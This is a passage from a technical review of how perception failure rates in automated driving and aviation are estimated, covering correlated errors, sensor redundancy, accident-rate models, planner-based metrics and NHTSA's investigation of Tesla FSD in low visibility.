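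### Failure regions that a search misses

A search may find one kind of failure and miss another. Suppose low sun causes crashes with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per run and tunnel exits cause them with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶. If the early runs find only the low-sun crashes, an adaptive sampler will concentrate on low sun. It may report 10⁻⁶ with a small standard error, although the true crash probability is five times as high. Splitting has the same weakness, because it produces all later runs by copying and altering the early runs it kept. Norden and colleagues note that which failures their method finds depends on the number of runs and on how freely the altered copies can move to new situations.

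As a precaution, the engineers can draw some runs from normal operation. If these make up 10% of the total, no failure can have a weight above 10, so a single unexpected failure cannot dominate the estimate. But with 100,000 runs in all, only 10,000 come from normal operation. If none of those fails in a new way, the 95% upper bound on the rate of undiscovered failures is 3 in 10,000, far above the 5 in a million that the engineers are trying to measure. Repeating the search from different starting points may find the tunnel exits, but even if it finds nothing new, some failures could remain undiscovered.

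A simulator can also miss a whole region of failures, for example if it does not reproduce the glare at a tunnel exit. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) addresses this by choosing which scenarios to run on the real system. The method uses the real results to correct the simulator's risk predictions, and it favours scenarios unlike those already tested so that it finds different kinds of failure. Because the method selects for expected failures, the share of scenarios that fail is again not the system's failure rate in operation.

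## From errors on single images to failures per encounter

A camera usually captures many images of the same person during an encounter. If the network misses the person in one image, the tracker can predict where the person has moved until the next image arrives, and a radar may detect someone the camera network misses. The failure rate per encounter can therefore be far lower than the rate per image, but only if the errors do not all occur together.

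### Ten chances to detect one person

Suppose a person is visible for ten images, the network misses each image with a probability of 0.1, and the tracker needs at least five detections to confirm that someone is there. The encounter then fails if the network misses six or more images. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{10-k}\approx 1.5\times10^{-4}$$

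or about one encounter in 6,800. Now suppose the network detects some people in all ten images and misses others in all ten. It still misses 10% of images, but it fails in one encounter out of ten.

Most systems fall between these extremes. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) uses the beta-binomial distribution to describe errors that several sensors share. The distribution works equally well for errors on successive images. Each encounter has its own miss rate, which varies randomly around the average from one encounter to the next. The more the rate varies, the more strongly errors on any two images of the same encounter are correlated.

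| Correlation between images | Failed encounters per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 720 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

The network misses 10% of images in every row. A correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a small test, makes failed encounters about 60 times as frequent. Correlation therefore both raises the failure rate and reduces the effective sample size of the test that measures it.

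The confirmation threshold, the number of detections the tracker requires, also affects false alarms. With independent errors, lowering the threshold from five to three reduces missed encounters to one in 2.7 million. But if the network reports a person at a given empty spot in 1% of images, the probability of a false alarm there within ten images rises from 2 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. If errors last for the whole encounter, changing the threshold affects neither rate.

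### Isolated errors and runs of errors

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, examine this problem for a camera system that detects other aircraft. They work for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. They distinguish isolated errors from runs of errors. An isolated error may disappear if a single pixel changes, so the next image is no more likely than usual to be wrong. Runs of errors occur in conditions that the training data hardly covered or that are inherently difficult.

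In their design, the neural network processes only single images, and a conventional tracker handles everything that depends on time. This keeps the neural network, the hardest part to verify, as small as possible. The tracker also has to stop a small error rate per image from adding up over time. At ten images a second, a network with one false alarm per 1,000 images has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in a minute. A tracker that requires several matching detections removes most isolated false alarms.

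Runs of errors are harder to remove. The Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, combines uncertain measurements on the assumption that their errors average zero and are uncorrelated over time. Cima and colleagues note that runs of errors violate this assumption. They recommend improving the training data to reduce these runs and checking average performance separately in different parts of the operating space. The public version of their report omits the detailed tracking analysis for confidentiality, so it gives no failure rate for the combined system.

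Many runs of errors have physical causes. A parked van can hide a pedestrian for many images in a row, and a dark coat stays dark from one image to the next. Berk and colleagues separate causes that last a few seconds, such as a low sun, a gust of rain or an object that reflects little, from weather and dirt, which last minutes or hours. Engineers can handle the longer-lasting causes with condition classes and the weighted sum, but the brief ones require a model of how errors follow each other within a class.

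### Measuring persistence

Engineers can avoid such a model by replaying recorded encounters through the detector and tracker and counting those that fail. But supporting a rate of 1.5 failures per 10,000 encounters takes 20,000 independent encounters without a failure. Short runs of misses are more common, so Berk and colleagues build up the rate of long runs from shorter ones:

$$\lambda_j=\lambda_{j-1}\,\Pr(\text{error }j\mid j-1\text{ errors in a row})$$

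where λ_j is the hourly rate of runs with at least j errors. The conditional probabilities matter a great deal. In the scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a crash follows fourteen successive misses of a stopped car. Suppose the network misses 10% of images, and each miss is followed by another with probability c. The probability that fourteen given images are all misses is then 0.1 × c¹³. This is 10⁻¹⁴ if c is 0.1 (independent errors), about 10⁻⁵ if c is 0.5, and 2.5% if c is 0.9.

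Extrapolating from short runs of misses is risky because isolated errors can hide a few persistent ones. Suppose 99% of runs have a harmless cause and a 5% chance of continuing after each miss, while the other 1% have a lasting cause and a 95% chance of continuing. Overall, 5.9% of first misses are followed by a second. If engineers applied this percentage to later misses too, they would expect fewer than one run in a million to reach six misses, but almost 8 in 1,000 would. The estimate has to use the probability that a run continues once it is already long, for which there are the fewest data.

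Counting isolated misses separately helps, because a tracker can usually bridge them. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) defines a miss as isolated when the detector's confidence score drops by at least a tenth, to below 0.6, and is at least 0.5 in the images before and after.

Other errors can also be dangerous in sequence. In a scenario from *The missing link* (2021), a system repeatedly misjudges an oncoming car's position, miscalculates its speed and turns left in front of it. In the proposed safety argument, engineers list the patterns of single-image errors that can produce such a sequence and use a formula to bound its probability by the probabilities of those patterns. They may need a different formula for each set of conditions, because errors that are nearly independent in daylight may cluster in rain.

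### Trackers that allow for persistence

A tracker that wrongly assumes independent errors can discard a real object. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give the example of a car that a lidar detector lost for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and its black paint absorbed the laser light. If a tracker starts with 99.9% confidence that the car exists and treats the three misses as independent, with a probability of 5% each, its confidence falls to 11%. Motro and Ghosh instead model each object as switching between a detectable state and an undetectable one that often lasts more than one time step, and the tracker's confidence then falls only to 87.5%.

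The same mistake can make a false alarm look real. In another recording, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together resembled a vehicle. The detector scored each detection as only 15% likely to be genuine. In a simplified calculation, a tracker that treats four such detections as independent evidence calculates a 99.8% probability that the vehicle exists.

Motro and Ghosh tested their tracker on ten street scenes with 281 vehicles. Their score combines misses, false alarms and confused identities, and the best possible result is 100. Modelling persistent false alarms raised the score from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a simpler one. Modelling persistent misses added only 0.2 and 1.3 points. The strong detector may have had few unexpected misses left, because the tracker already accounted for hidden vehicles separately. No tracker can help if the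 detector misses a person in every image, because tracking has to start from a detection.

### From a safety target to a permitted miss rate

Pai works in the opposite direction, from a safety target to the network's permitted miss rate. In the taxiing example, the pilots also look out for no-entry signs, so a malfunctioning alert counts as a minor failure, which may occur once in 1,000 flight hours. The safety assessment that Pai builds on divides this allowance among the components, which leaves 4 failures per 10,000 flights for missed signs. It then halves that figure to account for an average of two signs per flight and a flight time of four hours, which gives a target of at most 2 failures per 10,000 taxi operations.

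The number of images depends on how far away the camera can detect a sign and how quickly the aircraft can stop. At 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the aircraft travels 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking. If the camera first detects the sign at 85 m, that leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds of travel, during which the system uses twelve images.

Pai requires at least six detections, in any order, so the system fails if the network misses seven or more images. With independent errors and a miss probability of p per image, the requirement is

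$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{12-i}<2\times10^{-4}$$

The largest p that satisfies it is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which would give a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. In an earlier analysis of the same system, Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution, a less exact approximation, and got five detections and a permitted miss probability of 0.19. Pai's formula gives that combination a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

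Pai also sets a tolerable miss ratio, the share of the twelve images that the network may miss. It is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by the number of images:

$$\frac{12(0.1)+\sqrt{12(0.1)(0.9)}}{12}\approx0.187$$

This ratio allows two misses per encounter but not three. Even if errors are independent, a network that misses exactly 10% of images would miss three or more in 11% of encounters, although the tracker still confirms the sign with up to six misses. The ratio is therefore more useful as a warning than as a pass-fail criterion.

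Pai calculates that engineers need about 26,400 independent images to measure the network's error rate to within 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. The calculation leaves out false alarms and assumes a working, correctly calibrated camera.

Meeting the limit per image does not ensure that a network meets the target per encounter, because real images of a sign are correlated. Pai argues that the requirements remain valid despite this correlation because random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. But a network that misses one sign in ten in every image of that sign meets the limit of 0.1 and still fails 500 times as often as the target allows. Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between images, the beta-binomial model gives 81 failures per 10,000 encounters instead of the permitted 2. Engineers therefore have to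 test the encounter target directly, as Pai's separate requirement for the whole component allows. This test requires 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no failures.

### When two sensors miss the same object

A second sensor gives a perception system another chance to detect an object. If a camera and a radar each miss one person in 10,000, and their misses are independent, they will both miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses this multiplication to argue for two separate sensing channels, each able to guide the car safely by itself. If the software needs all its sensors to build one picture of the surroundings, mud on the camera may disable the whole system. The multiplication also assumes that the car reacts when either channel detects something, so false alarms from both channels add up.

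Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate the effect of dependence. If each sensor misses with probability p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)\approx p^2+\rho p$$

For rare misses, ρ is approximately the probability that the second sensor misses a person whom the first has missed. Suppose 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss the person. With p = 10⁻⁴, the probability that both miss is then about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the figure for independent sensors. Reducing each sensor's miss probability tenfold would reduce the joint probability only tenfold if the 1% stayed the same.

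Bad weather alone can create this dependence. Take two cameras with the miss rates from the earlier three-condition example, and suppose their errors are independent within each condition. Each camera misses 6.6 people in 10,000 overall, and squaring that rate gives 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. But both cameras perform badly in fog, so the correct result is

$$0.8(10^{-4})^2+0.18(10^{-3})^2+0.02(2\times10^{-2})^2\approx8.2\times10^{-6}$$

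This is 19 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from fog. If the second sensor were a radar that had the same average miss rate but was unaffected by weather, the simple multiplication would be correct. Different kinds of sensor therefore help most when they fail in different conditions.

Errors can still be correlated when networks are trained separately. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs and found error correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Changing the network's design or its starting values made almost no difference. Training each network on different data reduced the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, but also made the networks slightly less accurate. The errors coincided almost perfectly on the images that both networks classified with the highest confidence, so high confidence from two networks would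 be a poor safeguard against a shared error.

Training the networks to make different errors could bring the correlation down to zero, but made each network worse. Giving the networks views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, a simple stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough to give the full benefit of redundancy. These are small classification tasks with high error rates, so the correlations do not carry over to a camera and a radar in a car. The results are still good evidence that engineers need to measure independence instead of assuming it.

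### Majority voting with dependent sensors

Berk and colleagues analyse three identical sensors whose combined output is wrong when at least two are wrong. Each sensor makes one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours and takes a measurement every 0.05 seconds. The table extends their example to more values of the correlation, using their beta-binomial model for the higher values.

| Correlation between sensors | System errors per hour | Compared with one sensor |
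|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 240 billion times fewer |
| 0.00001 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 33,000 times fewer |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 34 times fewer |
| 0.1 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.8 times fewer |
| 0.5 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 times fewer |
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | The same |

A correlation of 0.00001 between the sensors' errors makes the system's error rate about 7 million times higher than if the errors were independent. The increase is so large because each sensor is wrong in only about one measurement in 700 billion, so two sensors would almost never be wrong together by chance. If a second sensor is wrong in even one of 100,000 cases in which the first is wrong, shared errors vastly outnumber chance coincidences. The system is still far better than one sensor. At a correlation of 0.6, similar to what Gottschalk and colleagues found between networks, voting would remove only about 10% of the errors.

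The correlation also determines how much testing the individual sensors need. Berk and colleagues calculate that it would take 19.2 million hours of error-free driving to show that a system with a single sensor makes at most one error in 10 million hours. With three independent sensors, each could make an error every 20 hours, and 40 hours of driving would be enough. With a correlation of 0.0001, about 5,900 hours would be needed. Their example is synthetic, and they expect real fusion software, which combines the sensor data in more sophisticated ways, to outperform a simple vote.

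These savings require proof that the correlation is low. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving this is about as demanding as a direct test, as is also the case for redundant software. If two sensors each miss one person in 10,000, the correlation has to be around 0.0001 for redundancy to deliver nearly its full benefit. Demonstrating that takes about 270 million encounters, compared with 300 million for a direct test of the combined miss rate.

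### Dependence between cameras, radar and lidar

Few published studies measure how often real cameras, radars and lidars miss the same object. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar software can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background, so both may miss a stopped car. Using different kinds of sensor reduces such shared causes of failure but cannot eliminate them. The framework represents them in a Bayesian network, where a shared cause raises the failure probability of every sensor that depends on it.

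Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify the causes of sensor faults as hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They provide 94 programs that add faults to recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar). The faults can last for several consecutive images, so engineers can test how well a tracker or fusion program handles them. But the user chooses when each fault occurs, so the tests do not measure how often two sensors fail together on the road.

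Two other works compare detectors directly. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) records, for each object, whether a camera detector and a lidar detector disagree, and relates the disagreements to the object's properties. This helps find objects that only one sensor detects, but objects that both miss produce no disagreement. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) measures shared errors. For each image, it calculates the proportion of outputs that all the detectors get wrong, averages this over the test set and subtracts the result from one. The score measures how often at least one detector is right, but the fusion software still has to determine which one.

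To measure on the road whether the camera and radar tend to miss the same people, engineers need reference labels that rely on neither sensor. Otherwise, a person both sensors miss would not appear in the data. Engineers can then check how many of the people missed by the camera the radar also missed. If the camera misses one person in 10,000, a million encounters produce only about 100 camera misses. Even if the radar detected all 100 people, the 95% upper bound on the shared miss rate would be 3 in a million, 300 times the rate expected if the sensors' misses were independent.

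## From perception errors to accidents

Even if every sensor misses the same vehicle, an accident follows only if that vehicle is in the way. Missing a lorry that is pulling away may have no consequences, while missing a queue of stationary traffic can be fatal. Estimating the accident rate therefore requires both the error rate and the probability that the machine is in a situation where the error matters.

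### Errors that change the braking decision

Oboril and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye call a perception error safety-relevant if it changes the safety decision of the car's planning software, so that the car makes an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or fails to make a necessary one. A safety-relevant error is severe if it can cause a collision in either of the two highest injury classes of ISO 26262, S2 and S3. A false alarm in the next lane is not safety-relevant if the car drives on as before.

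The definition also covers errors in position and speed. Reporting a vehicle as farther away or faster than it is understates the danger, as a miss does. For a car following another vehicle, such an error is safety-relevant when

$$d_{\text{perceived}} > d_{\text{safe}} > d_{\text{real}}$$

The safe distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving. The perceived distance to an undetected vehicle counts as infinite.

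The severity of a collision depends on the car's speed and how far away it first detects the obstacle. Oboril and colleagues assume that the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and they count a collision as severe if the speeds of the car and the obstacle differ by more than 30 km/h at impact. At 100 km/h, the car needs 62 m to stop. If it first detects a stationary vehicle at 60 m, it hits that vehicle at about 21 km/h. If it first detects the vehicle at less than 58 m, the collision is severe.

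False alarms matter less than misses in Oboril and colleagues' motorway example. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that makes the car brake hard for one second can cause a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 m away. The calculations therefore include only misses.

### Multiplying the error rate by the probability of danger

Their model multiplies the rate of severe errors by the probability of a dangerous situation, meaning one in which such an error would cause a collision. It then adds up the results for each speed range and type of error:

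$$\lambda=\sum_i v_i\sum_t r_{i,t}\,s_{i,t}$$

Here v_i is the share of driving time in speed range i, r is the hourly rate of errors of type t, and s is the probability of a situation where such errors are dangerous. Developers can add another sum over kinds of driving, such as city and motorway.

The benchmark is human driving. In 2019, German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such accident per 1.3 × 10⁵ hours of driving.

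The situation probabilities come from HighD, the drone recordings of German motorways, although these do not represent motorway driving well. A situation counts as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if it is close and slower. "Close" means that a collision would occur within five seconds if the car behind accelerated at 2 m/s². If the car behind is 5 m/s faster, the vehicle ahead is close at any distance under 50 m.

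| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Vehicle ahead braking | Close, vehicle ahead accelerating | Close, vehicle ahead at constant speed | Any dangerous situation | Share × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 23.4% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27.9% | 30.8% | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 64.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 12.6% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 11.5% | 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | | | | | 0.199 |

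If the miss rate is the same at all speeds, the accident rate is 0.199 times the rate of severe misses. (The paper gives this factor as 0.176 in one place, but that is the probability for the middle speed range alone, and its results use 0.199.) Dividing a target accident rate by 0.199 gives the permitted rate of severe misses.

| Hours per severe accident | Permitted severe misses per hour | Hours per severe miss |
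|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 |
| 1.3 × 10⁵ (human drivers) | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 26,000 |
| 10⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 |
| 10⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 million |

Oboril and colleagues suggest aiming for the last two rows, roughly 10 to 100 times better than human drivers.

They also ran the calculation in the other direction, with PointPillars, a published lidar detector. They found no public perception dataset for motorways that was large enough, so they used 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft dataset, containing 25,200 frames (lidar scans). Because the data lacked detailed speeds, they assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary and that the car was driving at the speed limit. Under these assumptions, the detector had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total.

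Seventeen frames in 5,040 seconds is 12.1 per hour (the paper mistakenly says per second). Multiplying by 0.199 gives one severe accident about every 0.4 hours, roughly 300,000 times the human rate. Oboril and colleagues chose the detector only to demonstrate the method and expect a production car with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

### When one cause produces both the error and the danger

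The multiplication is correct only if errors and dangerous situations are independent. Low sun can link the two, because it can both blind a camera and make traffic brake. Studies cited in *A novel method for predicting and mapping the presence of sun glare* (2018) found that glare slows traffic and contributes to accidents.

Suppose a car drives in glare for 1% of its operating time. In glare, its camera has severe misses 100 times as often as usual, and traffic is dangerous 60% of the time instead of 19.5%.

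| Condition | Share of time | Severe misses per hour | Probability of danger | Severe accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 1% | 10⁻³ | 0.60 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No glare | 99% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.195 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sum of both conditions | 100% | | | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Product of the averages | 100% | 1.99 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.199 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The correct accident rate is one per 126,000 hours, which is no better than the rate for human drivers. Multiplying the averages incorrectly gives one per 250,000 hours, about half the human rate.

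The error cannot exceed a factor of five here, because situations that count as dangerous make up a fifth of driving time. It can be much larger for rare dangers. For example, if a stationary queue is present 0.1% of the time overall but 3% of the time in glare, the product of the averages is too low by a factor of 15.

Calculating the product separately for each condition class and then adding the results solves the problem for glare. But a miss and a dangerous situation also both require a vehicle ahead. If there is one nearby for only half of the driving time, all misses and dangerous situations occur in that half. The probability of danger during a miss is then about 40% instead of 20%, and the simple product is half the true rate.

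*The missing link* avoids the assumption by using conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{crash})=P(S)\;P(E\mid S)\;P(\text{crash}\mid S,E)$$

S is a scenario in which the wrong behaviour would cause a crash, such as the left turn across oncoming traffic. E is a pattern of perception errors that can trigger that behaviour. The middle term is the error rate within the scenario, so engineers have to measure it on data from that scenario. In the glare example, severe misses occur at an average rate of 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour during dangerous situations, twice their overall rate.

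Engineers can calculate the middle term as a weighted sum over condition classes, but the exposure shares must be specific to the scenario. For example, rain heavy enough to reduce visibility is more common when the road is slippery, so its average share over the year would be too low for a scenario that involves skidding.

Putze and colleagues apply the same correction to the risk formula in ISO 21448, which leaves out some of the necessary conditions. They also add up the risk from every route to the same injury. In their example, ice slides off the roof of a lorry. The car behind may have kept too short a distance because it did not detect the ice, or it may detect the falling ice and swerve dangerously. The sum is an upper bound because it double-counts cases in which both happen.

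### When every frame counts as a new event

Oboril and colleagues treat each frame as a new situation, so a single miss that lasts several frames counts as several separate errors. They acknowledge this limitation.

In the lidar test, counting three misses instead of 17 frames would raise the predicted time between accidents from 0.4 to 2.3 hours. With only three misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 11 hours, even if the situation probabilities are exact. Counting frames also makes the result depend on the sensor's frame rate. At ten frames a second instead of five, the same misses would cover about 34 frames, doubling the predicted accident rate.

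A miss of a single frame seldom causes a crash, even in a dangerous situation, because the tracker can bridge it. A longer miss is more likely to coincide with danger, because a dangerous situation may begin while it lasts. Suppose dangerous situations begin at random and last ten seconds on average, with an average of 40 seconds between them. They take up 20% of the time, but a miss lasting 20 seconds has about a 51% chance of overlapping with one. Multiplying the rate of such misses by 0.2 would therefore underestimate how often they coincide with danger.

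### Situations that depend on the car itself

The model also assumes that an automated car meets dangerous situations as often as the human drivers in HighD. About 87% of the factor of 0.199 comes from being close to a slower vehicle driving at constant speed. How often this happens depends largely on the distance a driver keeps. If an automated car spent half as much time in this situation, the factor would fall to 0.112, and the same miss rate would cause 44% fewer accidents.

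An automated car keeps its distance only from vehicles it detects. If it misses a slow lorry 200 m ahead, it will keep driving until the gap is dangerously short. Recordings of attentive human drivers contain few such approaches, so they understate the danger when a perception system misses a vehicle for a long time.

How often a car meets each scenario also depends on where and when the system is used. Putze and colleagues note that a car will have a lorry in front of it more often if its ODD is limited to traffic jams, or if the system works only behind another vehicle. *The missing link* notes that developers may program a car to avoid busy roads because its detector performs badly there. Replacing the detector could then change the car's routes, and so how often it meets each scenario.

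### A model of hazards at intersections

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini et al., 2025) uses a model in which hazards and errors have a duration. The simulated car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is travelling faster or slower than 15 m/s, and whether it is braking. Braking means that there is a hazard to which the car must respond.

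The perception system overlooks each new hazard with a fixed probability. On a fast road between intersections, an overlooked hazard lasts 0.8 seconds on average before the system detects it or an accident occurs. A hazard can also disappear on its own, for example if the vehicle ahead speeds up. Accidents are serious in the fast states and minor in the slow ones.

If the system misses one hazard in 1,000 and the driving software is otherwise perfect, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours is 10⁻³ for serious accidents and 1.2 × 10⁻³ for minor ones. If it misses one hazard in 10,000, both probabilities are about ten times lower. Perception failures cause the most serious accidents on fast stretches between intersections, so Popov and colleagues recommend improving perception there first.

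These accident probabilities are implausibly low. A probability of 10⁻³ in 9,100 hours is about one serious accident in 9 million hours, a rate 70 times lower than that of human drivers on German motorways. If the car has to brake 100 times an hour, it overlooks about 900 hazards in 9,100 hours. The result implies that only about one overlooked hazard in a million leads to a serious accident. If 1% did, the car would have about nine serious accidents in the same period.

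Popov and colleagues acknowledge that some accident rates in the model may be impossible to measure accurately, so they try a range of values. They conclude that failures of the driving software affect safety far more than perception failures do. With perfect perception, a driving-software failure rate of 10⁻⁵ gives a 1.2% probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours. But this ranking also depends on the assumption that overlooked hazards are almost always harmless.

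Popov and colleagues' traffic data contain 3,111 cases in which a car left the state "fast, at an intersection, not braking". In only two of them did the car start to brake while still driving fast at the intersection. Yet the model gives this transition the highest rate of the seven possible ones, because the rate depends on how quickly the two cases occurred, not on how rare they were. If the seven transitions compete at the listed rates, as the appendix describes, this one occurs in about 25% of cases instead of 0.06%. The comparison between intersections and other roads is therefore also unreliable.

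Popov and colleagues conclude that hazards and perception failures influence each other, since a hazardous environment may be harder to perceive and a perception failure may create a new hazard. Their model could represent the effect of hazards on perception by giving each state its own failure probability. But their simulations that allow failures in all four braking states use the same probability for each.

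The two models make almost opposite assumptions about the probability that a miss in a dangerous situation leads to an accident. Oboril and colleagues count every missed frame as an accident, while the results of Popov and colleagues imply that almost no overlooked hazard becomes one. *The missing link* suggests measuring this probability by simulating random drives from the dangerous scenario, inserting perception errors and counting the crashes. Setting it to 1 is a cautious alternative if the resulting accident rate is still acceptable.

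### Scoring errors by their effect on planning

Several recent metrics measure whether a perception error changes what the car plans to do, an intermediate step between the error and a possible accident. An early example, from *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), compares the paths a planner predicts from the detected objects with those it predicts from the true objects. Removing one object at a time shows how much each miss would matter, and inserting invented objects does the same for false alarms.

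Such scores apply only to the planner that produced them. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore warns against comparing scores from different planners.

Other metrics do not need a planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) scores only visible objects that significantly affect motion planning, and compares the corners of bounding boxes instead of their centres. *EPSM* (2025) combines the risks from errors in detecting objects and lanes, and finds dangerous errors that precision and recall do not reveal.

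Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake. If an object moves at constant speed, the required deceleration is

$$a=\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R-\Delta v\,t)}$$

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s from 50 m away would need to brake at 4.5 m/s². For a miss, the score is the highest deceleration needed while the object remains undetected, and 4 m/s² or more counts as critical. For a false alarm, the score is the average braking multiplied by its duration, which gives the speed lost for no reason.

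This score can reverse a comparison based on counts. On the nuScenes driving dataset, one system produced 36,239 false alarms for cars and another produced 40,172, but the first system's false alarms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total. On a second dataset, the first system did better on both measures.

Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the critical thresholds, but many of those above them were also harmless. About 90% of the critical misses of cars on nuScenes involved vehicles outside the car's path. The method first checks whether a collision is physically possible, but ignores lanes and road boundaries. Using a stricter check instead reduced critical misses from 2,946 to 47. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, not to certify safety.

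Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use the planner to find where missing an object would matter. They insert hypothetical objects at many positions and record which ones would change the car's action from keeping speed to decelerating or braking hard. The map depends on the car's speed and current action, so it describes the automated car's situation instead of a human driver's. It does not give the probability that an object is at a given position.

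Braking was necessary in only 10% to 24% of frames in the three datasets. An episode is a run of successive frames that require braking, and it counts as missed if the car never brakes during it. With a standard detector and full-resolution images, the car missed 35% of the episodes on nuScenes, and a third of its braking episodes were unnecessary. These figures measure safety-relevant errors directly, but only for one simple braking rule and a single camera.

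A more accurate detector does not always lead to better decisions. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, doubled a detector's image resolution and scored the resulting braking commands against the true scene. The score changed in only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames and got worse in 40% of those. In one frame, the detector found a bus that it had missed at the lower resolution, but the system wrongly placed the bus in the car's path and commanded hard braking.

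Across all datasets and planners, 34% to 62% of the changes that affected the decision made it worse. The effect also depended on the planner. In 40 of 79 frames, the same change helped one planner and harmed another.

Even a correct score for a single decision may not predict what happens next, since the car can recover or get into more trouble. Pham Cong and Ho checked this in 70 simulated cases in which higher resolution changed the safety result over the following eight seconds. In 57% of these cases, the single-decision score predicted whether the result would improve or worsen. The 95% confidence interval of 41% to 73% includes the 50% expected from guessing.

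## Checking estimates against systems in service

After release, a perception system encounters real conditions as often as they actually occur, and drivers and other road users react to it. It also accumulates operating time far faster than any test fleet. A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate 300 million hours in 300 days, which is the amount of failure-free operation that the strictest railway target requires. But data from service has no reference labels. If a camera misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the car's log shows an empty road. Engineers mostly learn of a miss when it leads to a crash, and sometimes even a crash doesn't reveal it.

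### The investigation of Tesla's camera-based system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added degradation detection, software meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to warn the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that occurred after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

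On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed second stage. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, the software in the crashes NHTSA reviewed did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

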